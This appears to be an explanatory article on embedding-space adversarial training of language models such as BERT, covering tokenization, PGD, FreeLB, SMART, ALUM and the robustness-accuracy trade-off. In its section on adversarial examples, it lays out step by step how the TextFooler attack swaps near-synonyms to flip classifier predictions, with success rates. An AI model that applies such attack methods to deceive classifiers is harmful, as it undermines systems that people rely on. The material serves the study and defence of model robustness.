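# Adversarial training of language models on perturbed word embeddings: robustness, generalisation and overfitting

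## Word embeddings, fine-tuning and adversarial examples

Embedding-space adversarial training is a way of fine-tuning a language model, which represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, an algorithm shifts the embeddings a short distance in the direction that most increases the model's error, and the model learns from the shifted embeddings. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers use it to make classifiers withstand tampered pictures. In language processing, the training often raises accuracy on unaltered text but may not make the model more resistant to reworded text. Researchers have applied the method to classifiers, such as those that label film reviews as positive or negative, and to chat models that should refuse harmful requests.

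### From text to vectors

A neural network computes with numbers, so a language model first cuts text into units called tokens and then replaces each token with numbers. Whole words make awkward tokens because the vocabulary has to be limited. Neural translation models of the mid-2010s typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce any word outside them. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) addressed this by adapting byte pair encoding, originally a compression algorithm. According to the University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides, the procedure starts from single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a body of text into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into pieces, as when "unforeseen" becomes "un",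 "fore" and "seen" in an example from the course chapter *Tokenizers*.

Much of the research on classifiers uses BERT, a Google model introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). It has a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, each with its own row in a table of learned numbers. In the smaller of its two versions, each row holds 768 numbers, so the table accounts for about 23 million of the model's 110 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts). BERT adds two vectors to each token's row, one for the token's position and one for which of two sentences it belongs to. Twelve layers of computation then mix information between positions.

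Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings, even when their meanings differ. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, found that "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in a conventionally trained sentiment model. Both adjectives go with the same nouns, so training a model mostly to predict words does little to separate their embeddings.

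### Pre-training, fine-tuning and GLUE

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in two stages. The first, pre-training, used about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text.

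Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and continues training on labelled examples of one task. For classification, the researchers added a single output layer, which has 2,304 new weights when there are three possible labels and each vector has 768 numbers. They then adjusted every weight in the model, including the embeddings. This takes little compute, and anyone starting from the pre-trained model could reproduce each result in the paper within an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU processors.

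Researchers usually evaluate such models on GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets.

| Task | What the model has to judge | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 |
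| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question | 105,000 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another | 2,500 |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence still follows after a noun replaces its pronoun | 634 |

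### Loss, gradient and overfitting

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the model is. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that describes a review by six features, including the numbers of positive and negative words (3 and 2 in the sample review). The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and gets a score of 0.833. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns this score into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. If the review is positive, the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If it is negative, the loss is about 1.19.

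The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its slope. Lecture slides from Wellesley College compare it to finding the bottom of a river canyon by looking all round and taking the steepest way down.

One can also hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the six weights are 2.5, −5.0, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.7. If the review is positive, shifting every feature by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss lowers the score by 1.19. The probability of "positive" drops from 0.70 to 0.41, and the predicted label flips. Embedding-space adversarial training perturbs embeddings in the same way and then trains the model on the result.

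A low loss on the training examples is useful only if the model also does well on new ones. A model with 110 million weights can fit accidental features of RTE's 2,500 examples that do not recur elsewhere. In ordinary overfitting, performance on the training examples keeps improving while performance on new examples from the same source gets worse. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports a mild case, in which enlarging a network that recognises handwritten digits from 240 to 1,600 units per layer raised its test error from 0.94% to 1.14%. A common remedy is to hold back some examples and stop training once the error on them stops falling. Any technique that reduces overfitting is called a regulariser. Robust overfitting is the corresponding failure on attacked examples, and it can begin at a different point in training.

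### Adversarial examples in images and in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who took a photograph that an image classifier labelled correctly and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. They then moved each pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that raised the loss, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The radiology review *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the example, in which the classifier's label went from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%, although a person could not see any difference between the images.

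Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with the same arithmetic as in the six-feature classifier. If a model adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker moves each input by ε in the worst direction, the sum changes by ε × m × n. A photograph has many inputs, so the sum can change a lot even when ε is small.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a text example in which changing one word reverses a classifier's prediction. A BERT-based sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence.

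*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the word-substitution attack behind that example. TextFooler swaps words for near-synonyms until the prediction changes. It needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores, not its weights. It first deletes each word in turn to find out which ones matter most to the prediction. Starting with the most important, it gathers up to 50 candidate synonyms and discards those that have a different part of speech or that, by an automatic similarity score, change the meaning of the whole sentence too much. If any remaining candidate flips the label, TextFooler takes the one closest in meaning. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

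On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with about 17% of the words changed. Most of the drop comes from targeting important words. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy on MR was still 68.3%.

Some of these attacks succeed because the substitution changes the meaning of the sentence. Human judges gave the original and altered MR sentences (from an attack on a different network) the same label 92% of the time, which is high but leaves room for such changes. Jin and colleagues list failures of their method, such as replacing "shows" with "testify", or "kid" with "girl" in a task where the difference changes the correct answer. Attack success rates therefore somewhat overstate models' vulnerability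 to word substitution.

TextFooler is one of 16 attacks that Morris and colleagues collected in a shared software library. Others take substitute words from a thesaurus or from BERT's predictions, or introduce typing errors. The library is still used for comparison, for instance in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025).

### Why researchers perturb embeddings

Changing a pixel value slightly produces another valid image that looks the same, but words can't be changed by such small amounts. The six-feature classifier above flipped when its count of positive words fell from 3 to 2.9, along with other shifts, but no review can contain 2.9 positive words. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "robust" as an example. One can alter a letter or substitute a near-synonym,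 but neither change follows from the gradient, and neither is sure to raise the loss.

The remaining option is trial and error, but a sentence can have too many versions to try them all. If each of m words has n substitutes, there are (n + 1)^m versions, which is more than 10³⁴ for 20 words with 50 substitutes each. Attack programs such as TextFooler take shortcuts, but the search is still slow if it has to run for every training example. Altinisik and colleagues timed four passes over the IMDB training data. Ordinary fine-tuning of BERT took 79 minutes, while training against the fastest of the word-substitution attacks they tried took about 1,500 minutes.

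Embeddings avoid this problem because they are lists of real numbers, which an algorithm can shift by any amount. Training already calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the same calculation gives the gradient with respect to an embedding. In the same timing test, embedding-space adversarial training took 158 minutes. Miyato and colleagues, who used an earlier type of network than BERT, believed they were the first to improve a text model this way.

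The drawback of shifting a word embedding is that the new point usually corresponds to no word. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 points in a space of 768 dimensions, and a short step away from one of them almost never reaches another. The model therefore trains on inputs that nobody could type. Miyato and colleagues offered the method only as a regulariser and not as a defence because, they wrote, an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Later researchers have often hoped it would serve as both. Altinisik and colleagues still list as an open question how a shift in the embeddings translates into a change of text.

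### Two kinds of accuracy and two kinds of robustness

Studies of this training tend to report on "generalisation" and "robustness", and each word covers two different measurements.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test text from the same source as the training text. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on unaltered text from a different source. GLUE allows both to be measured on MNLI, which has a second test set from genres absent from the training data; the smaller BERT scored 84.6% on the familiar genres and 83.4% on the new ones. Altinisik and colleagues instead fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and tested it on Yelp reviews, which cover restaurants and other businesses. Their model trained on IMDB scored 93.5% on IMDB and 91.2% on Yelp. Their model trained on MR did better on Yelp (87.1%) than on MR itself (85.3%), perhaps because a typical Yelp review is several times as long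 and gives the model more evidence. The gap between a model's clean and out-of-distribution accuracy is therefore not very informative by itself, and it is more useful to compare two models on the same out-of-distribution text.

Embedding robustness is how well a model keeps its answers when an algorithm shifts its embeddings within a set radius, while text robustness is how well it does so when an attacker changes words or characters. The usual measure of text robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the model's answer as intended, so a lower rate means a more robust model. The rate depends on the attack. Against the same BERT model on MR, Altinisik and colleagues measured success rates of 82.1% for TextFooler and 33.8% for A2T, another synonym-swapping attack.

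Few studies measure all four. Miyato and colleagues tracked the loss on test reviews with shifted embeddings but never attacked the words. Altinisik and colleagues attacked the words in four ways but did not test whether their models withstood the embedding shifts used in training. If one of these models fails against TextFooler, it may never have become robust to shifted embeddings, or it may have become robust to them without becoming any more robust to changed words.

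## How worst-case embedding perturbations are computed and used in training

Embedding-space adversarial training nests one optimisation inside another. The inner optimisation holds the model's weights fixed and searches for the small shift in the word embeddings that most increases the loss. The outer one then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that shift. Published methods differ mainly in how thoroughly they search and how they define a small shift.

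### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote both parts as a single formula for image classifiers. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, use the same formula for text:

min over θ of E over (X, y) ∼ D of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ; θ), y) ]

- X holds the embeddings of one text, and y is its correct label.
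- D is the source of the texts, and E takes the average over it (in practice, over a batch of training examples).
- θ stands for all the model's weights, including the embedding table.
- f is the model and L the loss. Chat models, which have no single correct label, need a different L.
- δ is the shift, with one number for each number in X.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the shift under a chosen norm (a rule for measuring size), and ε is the perturbation radius.

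Mądry and colleagues describe the inner maximisation, in square brackets, as the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation as training a model to withstand the attack. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary fine-tuning. If training brings the expression close to zero, hardly any shift within the radius can produce a wrong answer. This holds only for the chosen radius and norm, and only if the inner search finds the worst shift, which gradient methods cannot guarantee for a neural network.

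### An example worked by hand

In a simple example, a classifier has two weights, 3 and 4, and its input is a single word with the embedding (0.2, 0.1). The score is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.0. The classifier predicts label +1 when the score is positive, which is correct here. The logistic loss for this label is ln(1 + e^−score), or 0.313.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is −0.269 × (3, 4), where 0.269 is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. Both components are negative, so lowering either coordinate of the embedding raises the loss. The norm determines how far the coordinates can fall. The L2 norm is ordinary length, so a radius of 0.1 allows any shift inside a circle of that size. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate, so the same radius allows any shift inside a square.

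| Bound (ε = 0.1) | Worst shift | New embedding | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| L2 | (−0.06, −0.08) | (0.14, 0.02) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| L∞ (each coordinate) | (−0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.554 |

For an embedding with two coordinates and ε = 0.1, the worst shift under the L2 bound points along the gradient and has length 0.1. The L∞ bound limits each coordinate separately, so the worst shift moves both by the full 0.1, each in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. This shift does more damage because it is longer, at 0.141. With n coordinates its length is √n × ε, so the difference is much larger for an embedded sentence, which has thousands of coordinates.

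Training then updates the weights using the gradient computed at the shifted embedding, (0.14, 0.02). With a learning rate of 1 (the multiple of the gradient that training subtracts from the weights), this step raises the weights by 0.053 and 0.008. Ordinary training, which uses the original embedding, would have raised them by 0.054 and 0.027. The shift therefore removes most of the increase in the second weight, which is the larger of the two.

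### A single gradient step

In this example the score is a linear function of the embedding, so the gradient gives the exact worst-case shift. A neural network's loss is nonlinear, so the gradient gives only roughly the right direction. The simplest method uses that direction anyway. In their 2016 paper, Miyato and colleagues join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one vector and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to it. The shift is then ε × g / ‖g‖, the same L2 formula as in the example. They treat the shift as a constant while updating the weights, and minimise the sum of the loss on the original text and the loss on the shifted text.

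Dividing by ‖g‖ gives every text a shift of length ε. A text that the model classifies correctly with near certainty has a tiny gradient, but its embeddings shift as far as those of a borderline text.

Because the embeddings are themselves weights, training could weaken the effect of perturbations of a fixed radius by making the embeddings larger. If the word in the example had the embedding (0.4, 0.2) and the classifier had the weights 1.5 and 2, the score would still be 1.0. An L2 shift of 0.1 would now lower it by only 0.25 instead of 0.5, although the model would be no better at its task. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalise the embeddings to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, weighted by how often each word occurs.

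A radius of 5.0 worked very well with this scaling. An average IMDB review has 239 words and their model used 256 numbers per word, so the joined vector has a length of about √(239 × 256), or 247, and the shift is about 2% of that. Zhu and colleagues leave the embeddings of BERT-type models unnormalised. Fine-tuning is short and uses small learning rates, so the embeddings may have little chance to grow.

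Random noise of the same length is a much weaker substitute for the gradient because, as Miyato and colleagues point out, a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the gradient. For a single BERT token, whose embedding has 768 dimensions, the component of the noise along the gradient is typically only about 1/√768, or 4%, of the noise's length.

### Projected gradient descent

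A single long step can overshoot or head the wrong way once the loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (It climbs the loss, despite its name, which comes from treating the search as descent on the negative loss.) One step under an L2 bound works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current shifted embeddings X + δ.
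2. Rescale the gradient to a fixed length α, the step size, and add it to δ.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction. This is the projection.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random perturbation within the allowed radius. In the L∞ version that Mądry and colleagues use, each step moves every coordinate of the perturbation by α, according to the sign of the loss gradient, then clips it to the range [−ε, ε].

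The search could stop at a local maximum with a much lower loss than the worst case. To test how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at clearly different points, but their losses were similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD. In a smaller check on RoBERTa, a language model with BERT's design and more pre-training, Zhu and colleagues found that runs from 100 random starting points reached almost the same loss. Both checks let the search run until the loss levelled off. Training on text typically stops after one to three steps, so it uses perturbations that raise the loss but are not the worst available.

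The outer step updates the weights, which can also change the worst-case shift δ. By Danskin's theorem, if the worst-case shift is unique, the gradient of the inner maximum equals the gradient of the loss computed while holding δ fixed, so this dependence can be ignored for small changes in the weights. Training can therefore find δ, freeze it and update the weights as if X + δ were an ordinary example. However, the theorem requires the exact maximum and PGD only approximates it, so the theorem motivates the procedure but doesn't prove that it works.

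### FreeLB

PGD wastes work. Each of its backward passes (the computation that yields gradients) could supply the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at almost no extra cost, but plain PGD training uses only the one at the final point. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps them all. For each batch of texts, with K the number of passes, the procedure of Zhu and colleagues runs like this:

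1. Draw a random starting shift δ, and set a running total of weight gradients to zero.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards on X + δ. The backward pass gives one gradient for the weights and one for δ.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to the running total.
4. Move δ a distance α along its own gradient, and project it back if it has left the radius.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K passes.
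6. Subtract the running total, times the learning rate, from the weights. Go on to the next batch.

The weights change once per batch, using the average of K gradients taken at K points along the ascent. This is equivalent to training on a batch K times as large, in which each text appears with K different shifts. The average includes the random starting point, before any ascent, but excludes the final point, because the last move in step 4 comes after the last weight gradient. FreeLB therefore trains on milder and more varied shifts than K-step PGD does.

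An earlier method, FreeAT, also reuses the backward passes but updates the weights after every step. Zhu and colleagues object that each shift is then slightly out of date, because it comes from a gradient computed before the latest weight update.

Dropout causes a similar mismatch. This regulariser switches off a random selection of a network's units, called a mask, at each training pass, so each mask produces a slightly different network. If each ascent step used a new mask, the search would find a shift that raises the loss of one network and then apply it to another. Zhu and colleagues use one mask per batch for all K steps. On the small RTE task, this raised median accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1%, a gain smaller than the spread between runs.

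FreeLB perturbs only the word-piece embeddings and leaves the position and sentence embeddings unchanged. It is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026).

### Smoothness regularisation

All the methods above look for a shift that makes the correct label less likely. Smoothness regularisation looks instead for the shift that changes the model's output most, whatever the correct label is, and penalises that change. The training objective becomes

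clean loss + λ × (largest change in output within the radius),

where λ is a weight that the researcher chooses. The clean loss is essential, since a model that gave the same answer to every text would have no smoothness penalty at all.

The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are the same. In the hand example, the classifier gives label +1 a probability of 0.731 at the original embedding and 0.622 after the L2 shift, so the KL divergence is 0.026.

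Now suppose the training label is −1, so either the classifier or the label is wrong. The loss on the original embedding is 1.313. Adversarial training on this label reverses the shift, which raises the score to 1.5 and the loss to 1.701, and then pushes the weights towards predicting −1 harder than ordinary training would. The smoothness penalty is still 0.026, for the same shift as before, because its calculation does not use the label. Smoothness regularisation therefore avoids amplifying label errors, and it also works on unlabelled texts.

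At a shift of zero the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which leaves the single-step method no direction to follow. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) uses second derivatives instead. Near zero the divergence is shaped like a bowl, and the best shift points up its steepest side. The divergence there is about ½ rᵀHr, where r is the shift and H is the matrix of second derivatives, and the steepest direction is H's dominant eigenvector. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H turns it towards that direction.

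H is too large to compute in full, but one gradient computation gives its product with a vector. The method draws a random direction, moves a millionth of a unit along it, computes the gradient of the divergence there and rescales the result to length ε. One round was enough for good results on images. In the hand example, one round gives the exact line of the shift, but the random starting direction determines which way the shift goes along it. The quadratic approximation is symmetric, so it does not capture that lowering the score changes the output slightly more (0.026) than raising it (0.023). In the 2016 paper, Miyato and colleagues applied the same one-round procedure to the embeddings of labelled and unlabelled texts.

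Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, applied the penalty to fine-tuning pre-trained language models. They add the KL divergences in both directions, which gives 0.054 in the hand example, and use the squared difference for tasks with numeric outputs, such as STS-B. The search takes one step from a random start under an L∞ bound. SMART also has a second component, Bregman proximal point optimisation, which penalises changes in the model's outputs on unshifted text from one weight update to the next. It compares the new outputs with those of a running average of earlier weights, to keep each update from moving the model far from what it has already learned. The gains reported for SMART as a whole come partly from this component.

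Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) propose ALUM in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*. ALUM keeps the smoothness penalty and drops the second component. It also uses the penalty in pre-training, switching it on after a period of ordinary training. In pre-training, the label is the word hidden from the model, and often other words would fit the gap equally well. Liu and colleagues say this is why they prefer a penalty that ignores the label.

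Altinisik and colleagues give pseudocode in which the two approaches differ in only two lines: the loss that the search maximises and the loss added to the clean one. They also analyse a model with a single weight θ that predicts y as θ × x, with a fixed shift δ added to the input x. The smoothness penalty on each example is then (θδ)², which shrinks θ towards zero just as in ridge regression, a standard form of regularisation. Training on the true label instead pushes θ × (x + δ) towards y, so its effect on θ depends on the labels.

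### Radius and norm

The radius limits how far a perturbation can move the embeddings, but its value is hard to interpret without knowing the norm, the scale of the embeddings and the number of coordinates. The main radius settings in the papers above vary by several orders of magnitude.

| Method | Norm | Radius | Ascent steps | Loss minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues (2016), true-label version | L2, normalised embeddings | 5.0 | 1 | Clean + shifted |
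| FreeLB, eight GLUE tasks | L2, whole input | 0.15 to 0.6 | 2 or 3 | Shifted only |
| SMART | L∞ | 0.00001 | 1 | Clean + 1, 3 or 5 × smoothness |
| ALUM, fine-tuning | L∞ | 0.00001 | 1 | Clean + 1 × smoothness |
| Altinisik and colleagues, true-label version | L2 | 0.003 | 3 | Clean + shifted |

SMART's radius limits how far each coordinate moves, while the FreeLB radii in the table limit the L2 length of the whole shift. A sentence of 20 tokens with 768 numbers each has 15,360 coordinates. If each moves by SMART's radius of 0.00001, the shift has an L2 length of 0.00124, about 120 times shorter than the smallest FreeLB radius of 0.15. Comparing the raw radii gives a factor of 15,000, which overstates the gap more than a hundredfold.

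Even two L2 radii may not be comparable, because the same radius is a larger relative change for a model whose embeddings have smaller norms. For one of their measurements, Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the radius to 1% of the norm of the embedded sentence, which is a better basis for comparing models. Papers can also disagree about a method's usual radius. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) cites Zhu and colleagues for 0.01 as a typical value, but Zhu and colleagues' appendix lists that radius only for WNLI, and radii 15 to 60 times as large for the other eight GLUE tasks.

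A norm bound also limits the size of a perturbation without accounting for where the embeddings of real words lie. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) replaces the L2 ball with the convex hull of the embeddings of a word's synonyms, so each perturbed embedding is a weighted average of the synonyms' embeddings. However, the method needs a list of synonyms for each word.

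### One bound for the sentence or one for each token

FreeLB applies its L2 bound to the perturbation of all the embeddings in a text taken together (the Frobenius norm). The perturbation can be concentrated on one token or spread across many. If it is spread evenly, a radius of 0.2 shifts each token's embedding by 0.045 in a 20-token sentence, but by only 0.014 in a 200-token review. A fixed radius is therefore stricter for long texts, and the best value for one dataset may not suit another. A per-coordinate bound such as SMART's doesn't depend on length in this way.

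Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, argue that tokens that matter more to a task should be allowed larger perturbations. Their method multiplies each token's perturbation by the ratio of its length to that of the longest perturbation in the sentence, so a perturbation half as long as the longest is halved again. This concentrates the perturbation on the tokens to which the loss is most sensitive. The method then bounds the perturbation of the sentence as a whole.

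### Steps and starting point

The number of steps and the step size can matter more than the radius. Each rescaled step has length α, so t steps starting from zero can move the perturbation at most t × α. *Searching for an Effective Defender* derives this limit and tests it on news classification. With a radius of 1, both PGD and FreeLB gave exactly the same results as with no radius. The paper's variant, FreeLB++, drops the projection and relies on the step count alone.

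The original FreeLB settings show the same effect. On SST-2, the radius ε is 0.6 and FreeLB takes two steps of 0.1. Each coordinate of the random starting shift is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, then divided by the square root of the number of coordinates, so the whole shift is about 0.58ε long, or 0.35 here. FreeLB takes weight gradients at the starting point and after one step, so the shifts it trains on are at most about 0.45 long, and most of that length is random noise. These shifts stay within the radius, so the projection never changes them. Raising the radius would change this training only by making the random start longer.

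SMART, by contrast, uses a step size of 0.001, a hundred times its radius, and rescales the gradient so that the steepest coordinate moves by the full step. Any coordinate with a slope more than a few per cent of the steepest therefore ends up at the edge of the allowed range, much as in the sign method. ALUM's published pseudocode uses the same step size and radius but leaves out the rescaling. In the hand example, following that pseudocode literally would lengthen a starting shift of 0.00001 by only half a per cent in one step, because the gradient of the smoothness penalty is close to zero there. Without the rescaling, a method can therefore end up training on nearly random noise instead of worst-case shifts.

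Li and Qiu object to random starts for another reason, which is that a word, unlike a pixel position, keeps much of its meaning from one input to the next. A shift that was harmful once is therefore a good first guess the next time the word appears. TAVAT stores one shift for every vocabulary entry, in a table as large as the model's embedding table. When a word comes up, the search starts from its stored shift and saves the new one afterwards. The method also keeps a FreeLB-style shift with a random start alongside these stored shifts.

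### The weight of the clean loss

FreeLB has no separate clean loss, so the original text affects the model's parameters only through its shifted copies. Miyato and colleagues' 2016 method and the true-label version of Altinisik and colleagues' method give the clean and shifted losses equal weight, so half the weight is on text that could actually occur.

In smoothness methods, the weight λ and the radius ε are partly interchangeable. In the bowl approximation with an L2 bound, the penalty is ½ × λ × ε² times the curvature in the steepest direction, so doubling a small radius has the same effect as quadrupling λ. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato and colleagues fix the weight at 1 and tune only the radius. Liu and colleagues keep the radius at 0.00001 and set the weight to 10 for pre-training and 1 for fine-tuning. Comparing two smoothness methods by radius or weight alone can therefore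 be misleading, even when both use the same norm.

### Computing cost

Ordinary training uses one forward and one backward pass for each batch. The single-step method with a clean loss needs two of each, because the backward pass on the original text can give both the weight gradient and the direction of the shift. PGD with K steps needs K forward-backward passes to find the shift and one more to compute the weight gradient at the final point, although Zhu and colleagues count only K. FreeLB needs K in total, so with three steps it takes about three times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

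For virtual adversarial training, Miyato and colleagues count K + 2 backward passes: one for the clean loss, K for the search and one for the penalty. For ALUM with one step, Liu and colleagues count two extra forward passes and one extra backward pass. The counts are consistent because ALUM's last backward pass handles the clean loss and the penalty together.

Pass counts are only a rough guide to running time. Liu and colleagues write that an ALUM step takes "approximately 1.5 times longer" than a standard one, which could mean 1.5 or 2.5 times as long. In their experiments, a run with 500,000 standard and 500,000 adversarial steps took roughly as long as 1.6 million standard steps, which suggests that an adversarial step takes about 2.2 times as long as a standard one.

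Altinisik and colleagues report using three ascent steps, which together with the clean and shifted losses should require about five passes per update. Yet in their IMDB timing test, training with the true label took only twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and training with the smoothness penalty took five minutes longer than that. They attribute the extra time to one additional backward pass per update, which would fit one ascent step better than three.

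## When theory predicts a trade-off between robustness and accuracy

Image classifiers usually lose clean accuracy when researchers train them on perturbed pictures. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked test images from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Zhu and colleagues cite drops of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Newer models still show the loss. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet models have clean accuracies of 50% to 84%, against 93.6% for an ordinary reference model, and a substantial gap remains when robust and ordinary models share the same architecture.

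Adversarial training often preserves or even improves language models' accuracy on unperturbed text. For example, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that search and reward models can become more robust without becoming less effective. If the theory behind the image results is sound, at least one of its premises must not hold for text.

### A task on which no classifier can have both

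The best-known argument for an unavoidable trade-off comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They define an artificial task with two equally common labels, +1 and −1. Each example has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the correct label with probability p and the opposite label otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

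Suppose the strong feature matches the label with probability p = 0.95, and each of d = 10,000 weak features has a mean of η = 0.03 in the direction of the label. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. This is more accurate than the strong feature alone, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely mostly on the weak features.

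An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can reverse the mean of the weak features by shifting them all towards the wrong label. Their average then predicts the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

If the attacker's L∞ radius is at least 2η, the theorem limits the robust accuracy of every classifier, meaning the share of examples it still gets right under the worst allowed shift. A classifier with clean error of at most e has robust accuracy of at most e × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature.

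The 19% follows from counting examples. In 5% of clean examples, the strong feature is wrong while the weak features point to the correct label. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on 1% of all examples, so even if every error falls in this group, it gets four-fifths of the group right by following the weak features. When the attacker reverses the weak features of an example from the other 95%, the result looks exactly like a clean example of the opposite label with a wrong strong feature. The classifier again follows the weak features four-fifths of the time, which is now a mistake, so it is right on only 20% of the 95%, or 19% of all examples.

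Tsipras and colleagues describe a classification task in which robustness and accuracy conflict however much training data is available. For a type of linear classifier, they prove that ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both, where p is the probability that the task's one robust feature matches the label. When p is 95%, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about five percentage points.

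### What the theorem assumes

The result rests on four premises:

1. No robust feature is perfect. If p were 1, the strong feature would give full accuracy with or without an attack.
2. The remaining accuracy comes from features that are useful only in combination.
3. The radius is large enough to reverse those features. With a radius of 0.003 instead of 0.06, the mean of the weak features falls only from 0.030 to 0.027, and the sign of their average is still right 99.7% of the time.
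4. The attacker can move every feature by the full radius at once, as an L∞ bound allows.

The fourth premise matters because FreeLB bounds the total (L2) length of the shift instead. Reversing all 10,000 weak features takes a shift of length 0.06 × √10,000, or 6, while a length of 1 is enough to bring the strong feature to zero. If the radius is just under 1, the attacker can lower the average of the weak features by at most 0.01. The average then still has the right sign 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature does. In this example, an L2 attacker too weak to erase the strong feature is also too weak to erase the others, so the trade-off disappears.

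### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error of any classifier into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed shift to change the answer. The equation follows from the definitions and does not imply a trade-off. A trade-off arises only if moving the boundary away from some examples puts others on the wrong side.

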